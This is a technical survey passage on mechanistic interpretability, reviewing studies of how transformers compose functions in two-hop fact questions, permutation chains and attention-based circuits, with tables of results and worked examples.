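Venuto and Venuto (2026) test the copying argument on individual table entries in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained an eight-layer model similar to GPT-2 on invented facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. In a two-hop question, the model has to combine two facts without writing the entity that connects them. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should infer when Barack's wife was born. Relations correspond to operators and entities to data symbols, although a relation need not be a bijection.

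The main experiments used 200 entities and 20 relations, which gives 4,000 facts. All of them appeared in training as single facts, but 5% never appeared in a two-hop example. In the ordinary training format, the model learned to combine the other 95%, even in unseen combinations, but its accuracy stayed near zero on questions made from the held-out 5%.

Earlier work had found that such models look up the first fact in lower layers and the second in upper layers. Venuto and Venuto therefore suspected that the model had not learned the held-out facts in a form it could use for the second lookup. They added a second version of each single-hop fact, in which a meaningless placeholder token shifted the entity and relation to the positions they occupy in the second half of a two-hop question. The added examples contained no new facts or two-hop questions. After long training, the model reached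 full accuracy on questions made from held-out facts.

They then removed parts of the new training data to see what was necessary:

- When only the held-out facts appeared in the shifted format, the model failed on questions made from them.
- When only some of the held-out facts appeared in it, along with all the others, the model succeeded partially.
- Without any two-hop examples, the model failed on all two-hop questions, even for facts outside the held-out set.

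The first result is the most informative because it shows that having a fact appear in the right position isn't enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the other facts connect the shifted format to the two-hop task. The last result resembles the failure of the step-by-step model trained only on the base set, which had learned every function but couldn't combine them.

On a larger and sparser dataset, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on held-out facts rose but did not reach 100% before training ended. Showing only some of the held-out facts in the shifted format did not help. Venuto and Venuto tracked accuracy and took their description of the internal circuit from earlier work. The results fit the idea that the new format creates a second copy of each fact in the upper layers, but nobody has looked for those copies in these models. An alternative is to reuse the same layers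 at several depths, which makes every table available at every step. According to Venuto and Venuto, an earlier study got a transformer to generalise to held-out facts this way.

### Learning rules or memorising pairs

Training settings can also determine which solution a model finds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used four operators: *a* adds 5, *b* adds 1, *c* subtracts 2 and *d* subtracts 8. Each input contained a number from 20 to 100, two operators and some irrelevant numbers. The model had to give only the final result, such as 29 for 23 *a b*. Of the 16 possible operator pairs, 14 appeared in training, and the test used the other two, *c d* and *d c*.

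The researchers varied weight decay and the size of the initial random weights, which they drew with standard deviation $d_{\mathrm{in}}^{-\gamma}$, where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.3 at $\gamma = 0.2$, 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.008 at $\gamma = 0.8$. With a weight decay of 0.01, models with $\gamma = 0.2$ did poorly even on new inputs for familiar pairs. Models with $\gamma = 0.5$ handled familiar pairs well but failed on unseen ones, and models with $\gamma = 0.8$ succeeded on both. More weight decay had a similar effect to smaller initial weights.

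Some models in the middle range gave the same wrong answer for c d and d c. They had learned that order doesn't matter without learning what each operator does.

Zhang and colleagues examined the inner workings of their models, which the two 2026 studies did not do. In a two-layer version, they cut the attention links that carried information about the second operator, so that the output reflected only the number and the first operator. They then compared the outputs for inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 a, 27 b, 30 c and 36 d, which all give 28. The outputs were very similar in models that generalised to unseen operator pairs and mostly dissimilar in models that didn't. This suggests that the models that generalised compute the intermediate result, while the others memorise each operator pair as a unit. The experiment is not a full causal test, because the researchers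 did not replace one intermediate result with another to see whether the final answer changed accordingly.

The models that generalised were also simpler by several measures. The input weights of their first attention layer clustered in a few directions, and their number embeddings formed a regular pattern instead of an irregular cloud. Zhang and colleagues believe a bias towards simplicity leads models to learn the separate rules.

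Composition is also the simpler solution for random bijections, since fifty tables contain a tenth as much information as 500 memorised pairs. But random tables lack the regularity of addition, where a model can place numbers in order and treat every operator as a shift. Stronger weight decay doesn't seem to be enough without such regularity. Pruthi and colleagues set weight decay a hundred times higher than Ramesh and colleagues did, and their direct models still scored zero on unseen chains of bijections.

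## Locating intermediate outputs inside the network

When a model composes two functions in one forward pass, the output of the first function should appear somewhere in the residual stream before the second lookup begins. The direct bijection models of Ramesh and colleagues are poorly suited to finding this output because they mostly memorised whole chains. Researchers have had more success with models that answer two-hop questions or multiply permutations, since many of these generalise.

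The positions where a model can compute an intermediate output depend on token order. A two-hop question such as "Barack, wife, born in" starts with the entity, so the model can compute "Michelle" at the token "wife", before it processes "born in". In the bijection prompt F G b d c, the operators come first, so the model can't compute F's output for b at any position before b. The construction with one block per step computes this output at the position where the model outputs the answer.

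### An eight-layer model with the linking entity at layer 5

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, introduced the two-hop set-up that Venuto and Venuto later reused. Their main dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, or 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer model on all of these facts, but again excluded 5% of them (the held-out facts) from the two-hop training questions.

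Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on new two-hop questions made from ordinary facts was still below 10%. Accuracy on these new questions approached 100% only after about fifty times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. How quickly the model generalised depended on the number of two-hop training questions per single fact. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before its training accuracy had levelled off. Adding more entities and facts at a fixed ratio made little difference.

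To find the linking entity, Wang and colleagues combined the unembedding readout with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Each question has the form $(h, r_1, r_2)$, where $h$ is the starting entity and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two relations. To test a single state, such as the residual stream at $r_1$ after layer 5, they replaced the token at that position with another of the same type that leads to a different answer, then patched the resulting state into the run on the original question. The share of questions whose answer changes measures how strongly the answer depends on that state.

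After grokking, the linking entity could be read from the state at $r_1$ after layer 5, and the answer depended strongly on this state. At the same depth, the state at $r_2$ still encoded $r_2$ itself, and changing $h$ or $r_1$ did not affect it. The second lookup must therefore take place in layers 6 to 8. In the example, the state at "wife" encodes "Michelle" after layer 5, and the later layers combine this with "born in" to get 1964.

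Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same transition in a model of the same size. After layer 5, the readout at $r_2$ gave less probability to the relation and more to the final answer. The layer number is probably specific to this kind of model and data.

### Why the second lookup fails for held-out facts

Wang and colleagues' model never learned to answer questions made from two held-out facts, even after two million training steps. Yet the correct linking entity was readable at layer 5 on these questions too, so the first lookup worked. According to the researchers, the lower layers contain all the single facts, but the second lookup fails because it needs another copy of its fact in the upper layers. Training does not push the model to store a fact there unless some training question uses it in the second hop. Ramesh and colleagues described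 the same copying problem for direct bijection models.

Storage requirements may also help explain grokking. With nine two-hop questions per ordinary fact, a model that memorises everything has to store 342,000 two-hop answers and 40,000 single facts. A model that stores two complete copies of the facts needs only 80,000 entries. Weight decay favours storing less, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that more weight decay made generalisation faster.

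A second task, in which the model compared two entities by an attribute such as age, supports their explanation. The model looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, at different positions, and used the upper layers only to compare them. Because it needed each fact at just one depth, it also succeeded with held-out facts. The two-hop failure disappeared when the researchers made the last four layers share weights with the first four, although the model learned to use held-out facts much more slowly than ordinary ones.

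Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested held-out facts in each hop separately. The model eventually answered questions with a held-out fact in the first hop and an ordinary one in the second, but never those with an ordinary fact in the first hop and a held-out one in the second. In another experiment, they removed some ordinary facts from the second hop of every training question. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, but could still use them in the first.

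#### What the upper layers learn from single facts

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers don't need to learn single facts, even though single-fact questions pass through them, because the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only have to put it into the output format. To test this, they fitted a linear map from the state at the relation token after a middle layer to the state at the same position after the last layer. For single facts, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 5 onward.

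At $r_2$ in two-hop questions, the fit from layer 5 was clearly worse, which they interpret as a sign of nonlinear processing. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if $r_2$'s state at layer 5 doesn't yet contain the linking entity, as Wang and colleagues found, no linear or nonlinear function of that state alone can produce the answer.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They continued training only the upper layers on the held-out facts, supplying each entity and relation as internal states instead of tokens. Although this training added no two-hop questions, accuracy rose substantially on questions with a held-out fact in the second hop. The upper layers had evidently lacked a usable version of those facts. A model that passed its states through the same layers twice also succeeded on these questions, without the extra training.

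Similar evidence comes from pretrained language models. Venuto and Venuto cite a study by Biran and colleagues, who copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. The models then correctly answered up to 66% of the two-hop questions they had previously got wrong. Presumably the linking entity had first appeared after the layers that could have used it.

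#### New facts in a model with shared weights

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested how well shared weights solve the problem. They took models that could already compose held-out facts and trained them further on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and two-hop questions about the old ones. The models could often use a new fact in the first hop as soon as they had learned it. They failed when the new fact was needed in the second hop, even though the readout showed the right linking entity.

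Shared weights should make a new fact available at both depths, so a missing copy can't explain this failure. A more likely explanation is that the model learns the new fact from an entity's input embedding, and the lookup does not respond to the different vector that represents the same entity in a middle layer. If so, storing F at several depths would not be enough for a bijection model, because each copy would also have to respond to its input symbol in the form the previous lookup wrote.

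The model needed about a million steps to reach this kind of solution, but it did so within 300,000 when He and colleagues added two-hop questions that used the held-out facts in both hops. They conclude that the extra training mainly brings poorly covered facts into a route the model already uses for the others.

### Applying permutations one at a time or in pairs

So far, the intermediate output has been the result of applying the first function to an entity. A model can also combine functions before it applies them to anything. This works for any chain of bijections because composition is associative, so the functions can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

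Let H swap a with b and K swap c with d. Like F and G from the first section, H and K are permutations (bijections from a set to itself) of the same four symbols.

| Function | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | c | a | d | b |
| G | d | c | a | b |
| H | b | a | c | d |
| K | a | b | d | c |
| F, then G | a | d | b | c |
| H, then K | b | a | d | c |
| All four in order | b | c | a | d |

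Suppose the chain F G H K starts from b. If a model applies the functions one at a time, F maps b to a, G maps a to d, H leaves d unchanged, and K maps d to c. The intermediate outputs are a, d and d. A model can also compose neighbouring pairs in parallel, F with G and H with K. The first pair maps b to d and the second maps d to c, so the answer is still c.

The product of H and K is a new function, not an intermediate output of the chain, and the model can compute it before the result of F and G is available. A model that composes functions in pairs may never compute the output after three functions unless another prediction requires it, so a probe for that output could find nothing even if the model composes correctly.

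In a transformer, the paired method can work on every position at once. If $a_t$ is the permutation at position $t$, the residual stream there after layer $\ell$ holds

$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1}\cdots a_t,$$

the product of the last $2^\ell$ permutations in order of application, or of all the permutations so far if there are fewer. Each layer doubles the length of the product, much as in the construction of Wang, Nichani and colleagues, so a chain of $L$ permutations needs $\lceil \log_2 L \rceil$ layers, or seven for a chain of 100. With one further permutation per layer, 100 permutations would need 99 layers. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes the paired method as the shallowest known solution that transformers can learn for permutations of five objects.

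#### Telling the two methods apart

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three objects (6 possible permutations) or five objects (120). At each position, the model had to give the product of all permutations so far without reading its earlier answers, so this was a direct format. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with twelve layers.

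For the patching test, they changed the first permutation in a sequence so that the final answer changed. They then ran the model on the changed sequence but restored the original states of the first few positions at one layer. The number of positions they had to restore to get the original answer back shows how far information about the first permutation has travelled by that depth. They also trained linear probes to read the correct product at each position. The two methods predict different patterns:

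| Measurement | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Positions to restore at layer $\ell$ | grows in proportion to $\ell$ | grows in proportion to $2^\ell$ |
| Products readable after layer 4 | about 4% | about 16% |
| Products readable after layer 6 | about 6% | about 64% |

In the trained models, both measurements grew roughly exponentially with depth, as the paired method predicts. Deleting the states at single positions also gave results consistent with that method. Every position mattered in the early layers, but only more widely spaced positions mattered in later layers. Li and colleagues found no model that worked through the sequence one permutation at a time. They caution that a model must show these patterns if it uses the corresponding method, but that the patterns don't prove it follows the method exactly.

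A twelve-layer model that handled one permutation per layer could not have processed all 100 permutations. The results are therefore weak evidence about which method a model would use for a chain of five bijections, where twelve layers are enough for either.

#### The parity shortcut

Some models combined the paired method with a parity shortcut. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce. A product of permutations is odd only if it includes an odd number of odd permutations, so a model can find its parity without tracking their order. In models that used this shortcut, parity was readable in the early layers, and the rest of the answer emerged later through paired multiplication. Some early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations. The clearest favoured them at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while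 no head in the comparison model without the shortcut did so at more than about 3%.

The order of the training data alone could determine whether a model learned the shortcut. Pretraining and architecture also mattered, but model size had little effect. Models without the shortcut generally performed better on longer sequences.

The parity shortcut would not help in the bijection task of Ramesh and colleagues, because their models predict one symbol at a time. Parity rules out half of the possible products when a model has to output the whole permutation, but with ten symbols, knowing that a permutation is even gives no information about where it sends a given symbol.

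### A readable intermediate output may go unused

In Wang and colleagues' model, the linking entity could be read from the layer 5 state even at the start of grokking, but the final answer hardly depended on that state yet. The model was mostly recalling the answers to its training questions directly, and the dependence grew only as it learned the second lookup.

Ye and colleagues studied this gap in more detail with a stricter kind of patching. They took the state at $r_1$ from one question and put it in the same place in another. Suppose the first question asks when Barack's wife was born, and the second asks for the birthplace of someone else's mother. If the transferred state functions as "Michelle", the model should answer the second question with Michelle's birthplace. Ordinary patching would count any change in the answer, but this test requires a specific new answer that neither question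 would have produced by itself.

The test worked best in the middle layers at the position of $r_1$, and the researchers chose layer 5 for their measurements. The table shows how often the unembedding readout gave the correct linking entity there at three stages of training.

| Source of the linking entity | Training questions memorised | New questions from ordinary facts solved | Held-out facts also usable in the first hop |
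|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Held-out fact | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

During the first stage, the entity from an ordinary fact was readable 92.1% of the time, but patching almost never produced the predicted answer. The model could not yet use this intermediate output to answer a new question.

The evidence for held-out facts is less clear. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference in the middle stage between entities from ordinary and held-out facts, but the direct readout gives 98.8% for ordinary facts and 81.3% for held-out facts. Readability then rose to 99.8% in the same stage that the model learned to use held-out facts in the first hop. Their claim fits better with a second measurement, in which they moved the state into a random question and let the model's remaining layers decode it. This gave 99.9% for ordinary facts and 98.6% for held-out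 facts.

#### Why the entity is readable so early

The model can't use later tokens, so its state at $r_1$ is the same whether the prompt ends there or continues with $r_2$. A prompt that ends at $r_1$ is a single-fact question whose answer is the linking entity. Training on single facts therefore tends to make the entity readable at $r_1$, whether or not the model can answer two-hop questions.

Ye and colleagues also removed this pressure for ordinary facts by training a model on two-hop questions made from them, but including only the held-out facts as single facts. At first, the model could answer some of the missing single-fact questions, but it later lost this ability while it improved at two-hop questions. It seems to have kept using the linking entity in a form that it could no longer turn into an output token. When the researchers removed only some of the ordinary single facts, the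 model recovered the missing ones.

Direct bijection models have no such pressure to make intermediate outputs readable. Prompts with one real function and prompts with two have different operator tokens, which come before the data, so the two tasks never share a state at a data token. A model could compose F and G correctly without F's output appearing in the unembedding readout.

#### Signs that the model uses the entity

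The similarity between states that represent the same entity was a better indicator of composition. For example, "Michelle" can be the answer to many single-fact questions. In the memorisation stage, these questions produced rather different vectors at layer 5. The vectors from ordinary facts became more alike as the model learned to answer new questions. The vectors from held-out facts became similar to these later, when the model learned to use such facts in the first hop.

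Zhang and colleagues tested whether this similarity matters by replacing the linking entity's state in a two-hop question with a state for the same entity from another fact. If the upper layers can use either state, the answer should stay correct. It rarely did early in training, but it did more often as accuracy on new questions rose, first for ordinary facts and later for held-out ones. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers much worse, so the model depended on that state.

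Even when the vectors for each entity are similar, the model needs a working second lookup to answer new questions. When Ye and colleagues trained the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors for each entity became similar early, but accuracy on new questions took longer to rise.

In the shared-weight models of He and colleagues, the linking entity also became readable before the model could answer reliably. On questions with held-out facts, it was readable by about 300,000 steps, but reliable answers took about a million. One variant was trained on extra questions that used the held-out facts only in the second hop. It became accurate on the test questions, although the correct linking entity never appeared reliably in the readout. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking" and conclude that the model did not reason through the linking entity.

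The readout alone can't establish that, because the entity might be present in another form. The model could also memorise new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones, which gives their conclusion some support.

Information can also remain readable after the network stops using it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the count was still readable in the final layer of the object-counting models, although attention apparently no longer passed it on.

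### Two mechanisms in pretrained language models

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate outputs in language models trained on ordinary text. They mainly studied the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each prompt contained ten input-output pairs and then a new input, without naming the functions. They analyzed cases where the model could perform each step separately and also got the composition right.

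When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite was readable in the middle layers. For "bogus", the sequence is "authentic" and then "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director from the film's title, the director's name did not show up before the year. In 82% of individual cases, the strongest trace of an intermediate output was either very weak or quite strong, so most cases were similarly clear.

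The model tended to show no intermediate output on tasks where adding one fixed vector to any input's embedding brings it close to the vector for the correct answer. This relationship explained about 65% of the variation between tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to which mechanism the model seemed to use, and intermediate outputs were often readable even when the final answer was wrong.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used patching to test whether the readable intermediate outputs affected the model's answers. They took a middle-layer state from a prompt that asked for the German opposite of one word and put it into a prompt that asked for the Spanish opposite of another. The second prompt's original answer became much less likely, and the Spanish opposite of the first word became more likely. The model had therefore translated the transferred English opposite into Spanish. The German opposite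 also became more likely, so the state also carried information about the first prompt's task or answer. Patching had smaller effects where no intermediate output was readable.

These cases may still involve an intermediate output that neither the readout nor a second decoding method detected. The results are good evidence that models differ in how they process tasks with the same formal structure, but weaker evidence that the direct cases contain no intermediate step.

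### Attention and MLP layers in these models

None of these studies fully separates the work of attention from that of the MLP layers. The patching experiments replace whole residual-stream states, which contain everything both kinds of layer have added by that point. The experiments therefore locate an intermediate output at a depth and token position, but don't show which kind of layer produced it.

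In the two-hop model, the linking entity is at $r_1$ after layer 5, but the model gives its final answer at $r_2$. Only attention can carry the entity from one position to the other. The operator, $r_2$, is therefore already in place and attention fetches the entity, whereas in the hand-built bijection transformer the data symbol is already in place and attention fetches the operator. Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention links directly and reached the same conclusion about the upper layers as in their linear-map experiment. But this doesn't identify the layers that turn the entity and $r_2$ into the answer.

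The attention maps of Li and colleagues have a similar limit. In models without the parity shortcut, the strongest attention links form a rough tree in which later layers read from positions further apart. This pattern is consistent with multiplying in pairs and shows where each product could get its inputs. The maps do not show whether an MLP does the multiplication, and some constructions compose functions with attention alone.

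A finer patching experiment could settle whether attention delivers the linking entity and the MLPs perform the second lookup in the two-hop model. Researchers would replace the attention outputs at $r_2$ in layers 6 to 8 with those from a question that has the same $r_2$ but a different linking entity. If attention delivers the entity, the answer should change to match the new entity. They would then repeat the replacement while holding the MLP outputs in those layers at their original values. If the MLPs perform the second lookup, the new answer should no longer appear.

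## Functions that attention carries out itself

Besides bijections, Ramesh and colleagues used permutations of positions, which rearrange the symbols without changing them. An MLP layer can apply a bijection at a single position, but only attention can move symbols between positions, as a permutation requires. Ramesh and colleagues studied the mechanism only for bijections, so the evidence on how attention carries out a function comes from other tasks.

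### Changing symbols and moving them

Let R be the rearrangement that reverses a string of three tokens. For the string b d c, the table compares R with F, the bijection from the first section.

| Output token | F gives | Made from | R gives | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, the first token | c | c, the third token |
| 2 | b | d, the second token | d | d, the second token |
| 3 | d | c, the third token | b | b, the first token |

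For a string $x_1 x_2 x_3$, output $i$ is $F(x_i)$ under the bijection $F$ and $x_{4-i}$ under the rearrangement $R$, which reverses the string. $F$ can produce a symbol that isn't in the prompt, which the model has to get from its weights. $R$ only reorders symbols already in the prompt, so attention can apply it by copying the right symbol to each position, with no further lookup.

The two kinds of operator also affect attention differently. With the prompt F b d c, the symbol to transform is always two places behind the current token, whichever bijection F is, so a model can use the same attention map for every bijection. With the prompt R b d c, the model has to read the current token for the first output, the token two places back for the second, and the token four places back for the third. Another rearrangement would require other distances, so the right place to read depends on the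 operator.

A two-layer model could handle this by fetching R in the first layer and using it in the second to choose where to read. The iteration head of Cabannes and colleagues works similarly, with an MLP computing the position that the next attention layer reads from. Alternatively, several heads could copy all the data tokens to the current position, each along its own directions, and an MLP could then keep the one that R selects, so that attention would be needed only to move the symbols. Ramesh and colleagues found that direct models generalise well when a chain pairs one bijection with one rearrangement, but they did not examine which of these methods the models use.

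### A circuit that works with positions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a function of this kind through a trained model. Each of their prompts starts with a question and then gives the definitions needed to answer it. For example, the question might be A S B, with these definitions:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The last definition shows that the function S gives the colour of the symbol after it, then of the symbol before it, then of the symbol after it again. The answer to A S B is therefore blue red blue. In another prompt S may do something else, and A may have another colour, so the model can't store either meaning in its weights. There are six colours and nine symbols, and each prompt defines three or four colours and two to four functions. Functions take one or two arguments and produce two to five colours.

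The model is an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder processes the whole prompt, and each position in it can read all the others. The decoder writes the answer one token at a time and reads from the encoder through additional attention layers, called cross-attention. Both halves have two layers with eight heads per attention layer, and the vectors have 128 entries. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model got 94% of 2,000 test prompts right. Individual definitions could recur from training, but the combinations were new. (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, an earlier version of the paper, gave 98%.)

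#### Unbind, rebind and produce

Tang and colleagues describe three steps. The model first unbinds the function from the symbols in its definition, so that "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third", counting S as the second token. It then rebinds those places to the symbols in the question, where A is first and B is third. Finally, it produces the colours in the order the function requires. The table shows which heads do this in the example.

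| Step | Head | Where it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbind | Primitive-Retrieval and Function-Retrieval | from each colour in "pink blue pink" to its symbol and to S | pink gets "third", blue gets "first" |
| Rebind | Question-Broadcast | from A and B in the definitions to A and B in the question | A gets "first", B gets "third" |
| Rebind | Primitive-Pairing | from each colour to its symbol | red gets "first", blue gets "third" |
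| Produce | RHS-Scanner | from the decoder to each colour in "pink blue pink" in turn | "third", "first", "third" |
| Produce | Output | from the decoder to the colour with the matching place | blue, red, blue |

Blue ends up with two places, "first" from the definition of S and "third" from the question. The model keeps them apart because places from the definition form the Output Head's query and places from the question form its keys. A query for "third" therefore matches the colour that is third in the question.

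#### Tests of the circuit

Working backwards from the answer, the researchers measured how much each decoder head added to the score of the correct colour. The Output Head contributed the most. For each of the first three colours in an answer, it attended mainly to the correct next colour more than 90% of the time. Two similar heads partly took over for later colours. The vectors the Output Head wrote were closely aligned with the unembedding vectors of the same colours, so an unembedding readout taken just after this head should show the answer, unlike in the bijection models, where accuracy rarely rose after an attention layer.

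To find the heads that supply the Output Head, the researchers replaced the outputs of all but one encoder head with their averages and checked whether the Output Head still attended to the right colour. This procedure misses heads that provide only part of the necessary information, so in those cases they removed one head at a time. The Primitive-Retrieval and Function-Retrieval Heads each provided only part of the information. Keeping only these two preserved information about places in the definition, while removing either one disrupted it. Removing the Question-Broadcast Head together with a similar head erased information about places in the question from the Primitive-Pairing Head's output.

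These ablations show what information reaches the next head, not whether the final answer changes. Removing any single head had little effect on accuracy, because other heads do similar work.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect on answers more directly with a steering experiment. They swapped the places of A and B in what the Question-Broadcast Head copies and held the Output Head's queries fixed. If the explanation is right, the Output Head should then select red where it had selected blue, and the reverse. Its attention shifted as predicted, while randomly shuffling the places had no such systematic effect. The scores of the swapped colours rose and those of the correct colours fell, but accuracy dropped only from 94% to 76%. Most answers stayed correct, probably because the redundant heads still carried the original places. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses this circuit,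 but it also shows that the model can reach the answer in other ways.

The researchers found the same main heads in a second model, which had three layers in each half, four heads per attention layer and longer functions. One head did the work of both Primitive-Pairing and Primitive-Retrieval. The first model could use S only as the second token. When the researchers changed A S B to S A B, accuracy fell to chance, much as the in-order bijection model failed when a function was out of place.

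#### What the study leaves out

Every layer of the model also has an MLP, but Tang and colleagues analysed only the attention heads. They left out the MLPs because an earlier study of a different task in GPT-2 small had found them less relevant to tasks that copy patterns from the prompt. Their analysis therefore can't measure the MLPs' share of the work.

At least one step might need an MLP. To determine that D comes third in B S D, the model has to compare the positions of D and S. Tang and colleagues attribute this comparison to the RHS-Scanner Head, but in the iteration head an MLP performs the corresponding subtraction. The encoder's last MLP could do the same here, since it comes between the two retrieval heads and the RHS-Scanner Head.

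The researchers also trained linear probes to identify each function from the model's activations, and the probes did no better than chance. They conclude that the model stores no explicit vector for the function and instead follows the pattern in the function's definition. In the bijection models, by contrast, each operator has a fixed meaning and its own learned vector.

The definitions A = red and B = blue also form a small lookup table from symbols to colours. Attention can read this table because its entries are tokens in the prompt. So where the model gets a function matters, as well as whether the function changes symbols or positions. Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish between rules that a model extracts from the prompt and fixed transformations whose outputs are absent from the input. They say models often implement these fixed transformations in MLP layers.

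### A bijection stored in attention weights

Attention layers can also store fixed transformations. The construction of Wang, Nichani and colleagues composes learned and given bijections using about $\log_2 k$ attention layers and no MLP layers. It stores the learned bijections in the first layer's combined key-query matrix, which determines how strongly each position attends to every other position.

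Suppose the model has learned F, which does not appear in the prompt. The prompt lists G in four positions, one for each symbol. Position a contains d because G sends a to d, and positions b, c and d contain c, a and b respectively. The layer has to work out what F followed by G does to every symbol.

With the symbols in alphabetical order, the relevant part of the key-query matrix is

$$W_{KQ} = \beta \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

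This is the table of F multiplied by a large number $\beta$. The second column belongs to b, and its 1 is in the first row because F sends b to a. When position b computes its attention scores, position a gets a score of $\beta$ and the others get 0. The softmax then gives position a the weight

$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + 3},$$

which is 98% for $\beta = 5$ and above 99.9% for $\beta = 10$. Position b therefore reads the content of position a, which is d. The value matrix copies this d into an empty part of the residual stream at position b, so that it doesn't overwrite anything. All four positions do this at once:

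| Position | F sends it to | So it reads | And stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | position c | a |
| b | a | position a | d |
| c | d | position d | b |
| d | b | position b | c |

The last column is exactly F followed by G, because each position read from a location set by F, and G set the value there. In the one-layer construction of Ramesh and colleagues, by contrast, the attention scores specify only the operator's location, and the MLP stores what the operator does.

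With $k$ learned bijections on $N$ symbols, the first key-query matrix holds $kN$ such links. Later layers store no more tables. In those layers, each position uses the result it has already computed as the address from which to read the result of the next stretch of the chain.

#### Why this does not replace the MLP in the bijection task

The construction works only if the prompt lists the given bijections entry by entry. In the prompt F b d c, no position represents a, so attention can't follow the link from b to a.

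The construction also relies on its input vectors, which have a separate entry for every pair of a learned bijection and a symbol. The vector at each position therefore already combines an operator with the symbol it applies to, which a bijection model has to do itself. For 21 functions and ten symbols, the vectors would need 210 entries, the same as the number of hidden units in the hand-built MLP.

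A head can also store a table in its value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study prompts that contain a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens. They prove that a single attention layer can store all the answers without an MLP if it has enough weights, roughly in proportion to the number of facts. With an MLP of about that size, the attention layer needs only enough capacity to find the two relevant tokens. Their trained models showed a similar trade-off between attention weights and MLP weights.

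The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer, as with capitals and presidents. Adding two contributions can then be enough. "France" can raise the scores of Paris and of the French president, while "capital" raises the scores of all capitals, so Paris gets the highest total. Bijections on one alphabet violate the assumption because they all have the same possible outputs. By the earlier argument about sums, adding a contribution from the operator to one from the symbol cannot select the right output for two different bijections. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that attention could store the operator tables of Ramesh and colleagues in this way.

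Even where attention can store a table, a model may still store it in its MLPs. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) found that attention heads can memorise associations and that their accuracy grows linearly with the number of parameters, while accuracy scaled differently in a model with one head and an MLP. The paper suggests that the MLPs' greater capacity could explain why large language models store facts there.

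### What training does with these constructions

Wang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can write a learned bijection into the key-query matrix. When training starts, this matrix is zero and attention is uniform. Suppose the model has to apply F and then G to b, and the correct answer is d. A gradient step increases attention from position b to positions that contain d. In the listing of G, d is at position a. A different G changes the answer, but the answer is still at position a because F always maps b to a. In the listings of the other given bijections, the answer's position varies at random, so their contributions cancel on average, leaving the link from b to a, which is the entry of F for b.

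This proof covers a simplified form of training. Each key-query matrix gets its main update in a single large step, and Wang and colleagues fix the value matrices in advance to copy the right part of the residual stream. The value matrices contain no information about F, but the model could not have learned them by the same method, because their average gradient is zero if they start at zero. Above all, the model has no MLP, so the proof can't show which kind of layer would learn the table if both were available.

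Models built to match the theory learned to compose bijections on five symbols, combining eight or sixteen learned ones with an equal number of given ones. The researchers then trained a more ordinary transformer, with MLPs and learned embeddings, on chains containing four of each kind. It learned the task from a mixture of short and long chains but not from the long chains alone. They measured its loss but did not check whether attention or the MLPs stored the learned bijections, so this question remains open in the experiments too.

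### Freezing attention or MLP weights

One way to compare the two kinds of layer is to stop one of them from learning. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained an ordinary transformer and three restricted versions of it:

- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLPs at their random starting weights.
- Frozen-QK does the same with the query and key weights, but attention still depends on the input, and the value weights can learn.
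- MixiT replaces the attention map with a fixed random one that is the same for every input.

Two of the test tasks require finding information in the prompt. In the retrieval task, the prompt contains up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model has to give that key's value. In the k-hop task, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this up to 16 times. A third task requires memorising 262,144 random associations, each with one of 512 possible values.

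| Model | k-hop | Retrieval | Memorisation | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-MLP | 99.89% | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Frozen-QK | 96.73% | 97.01% | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 48.58% | 11.24% | 67% | 2.18 |

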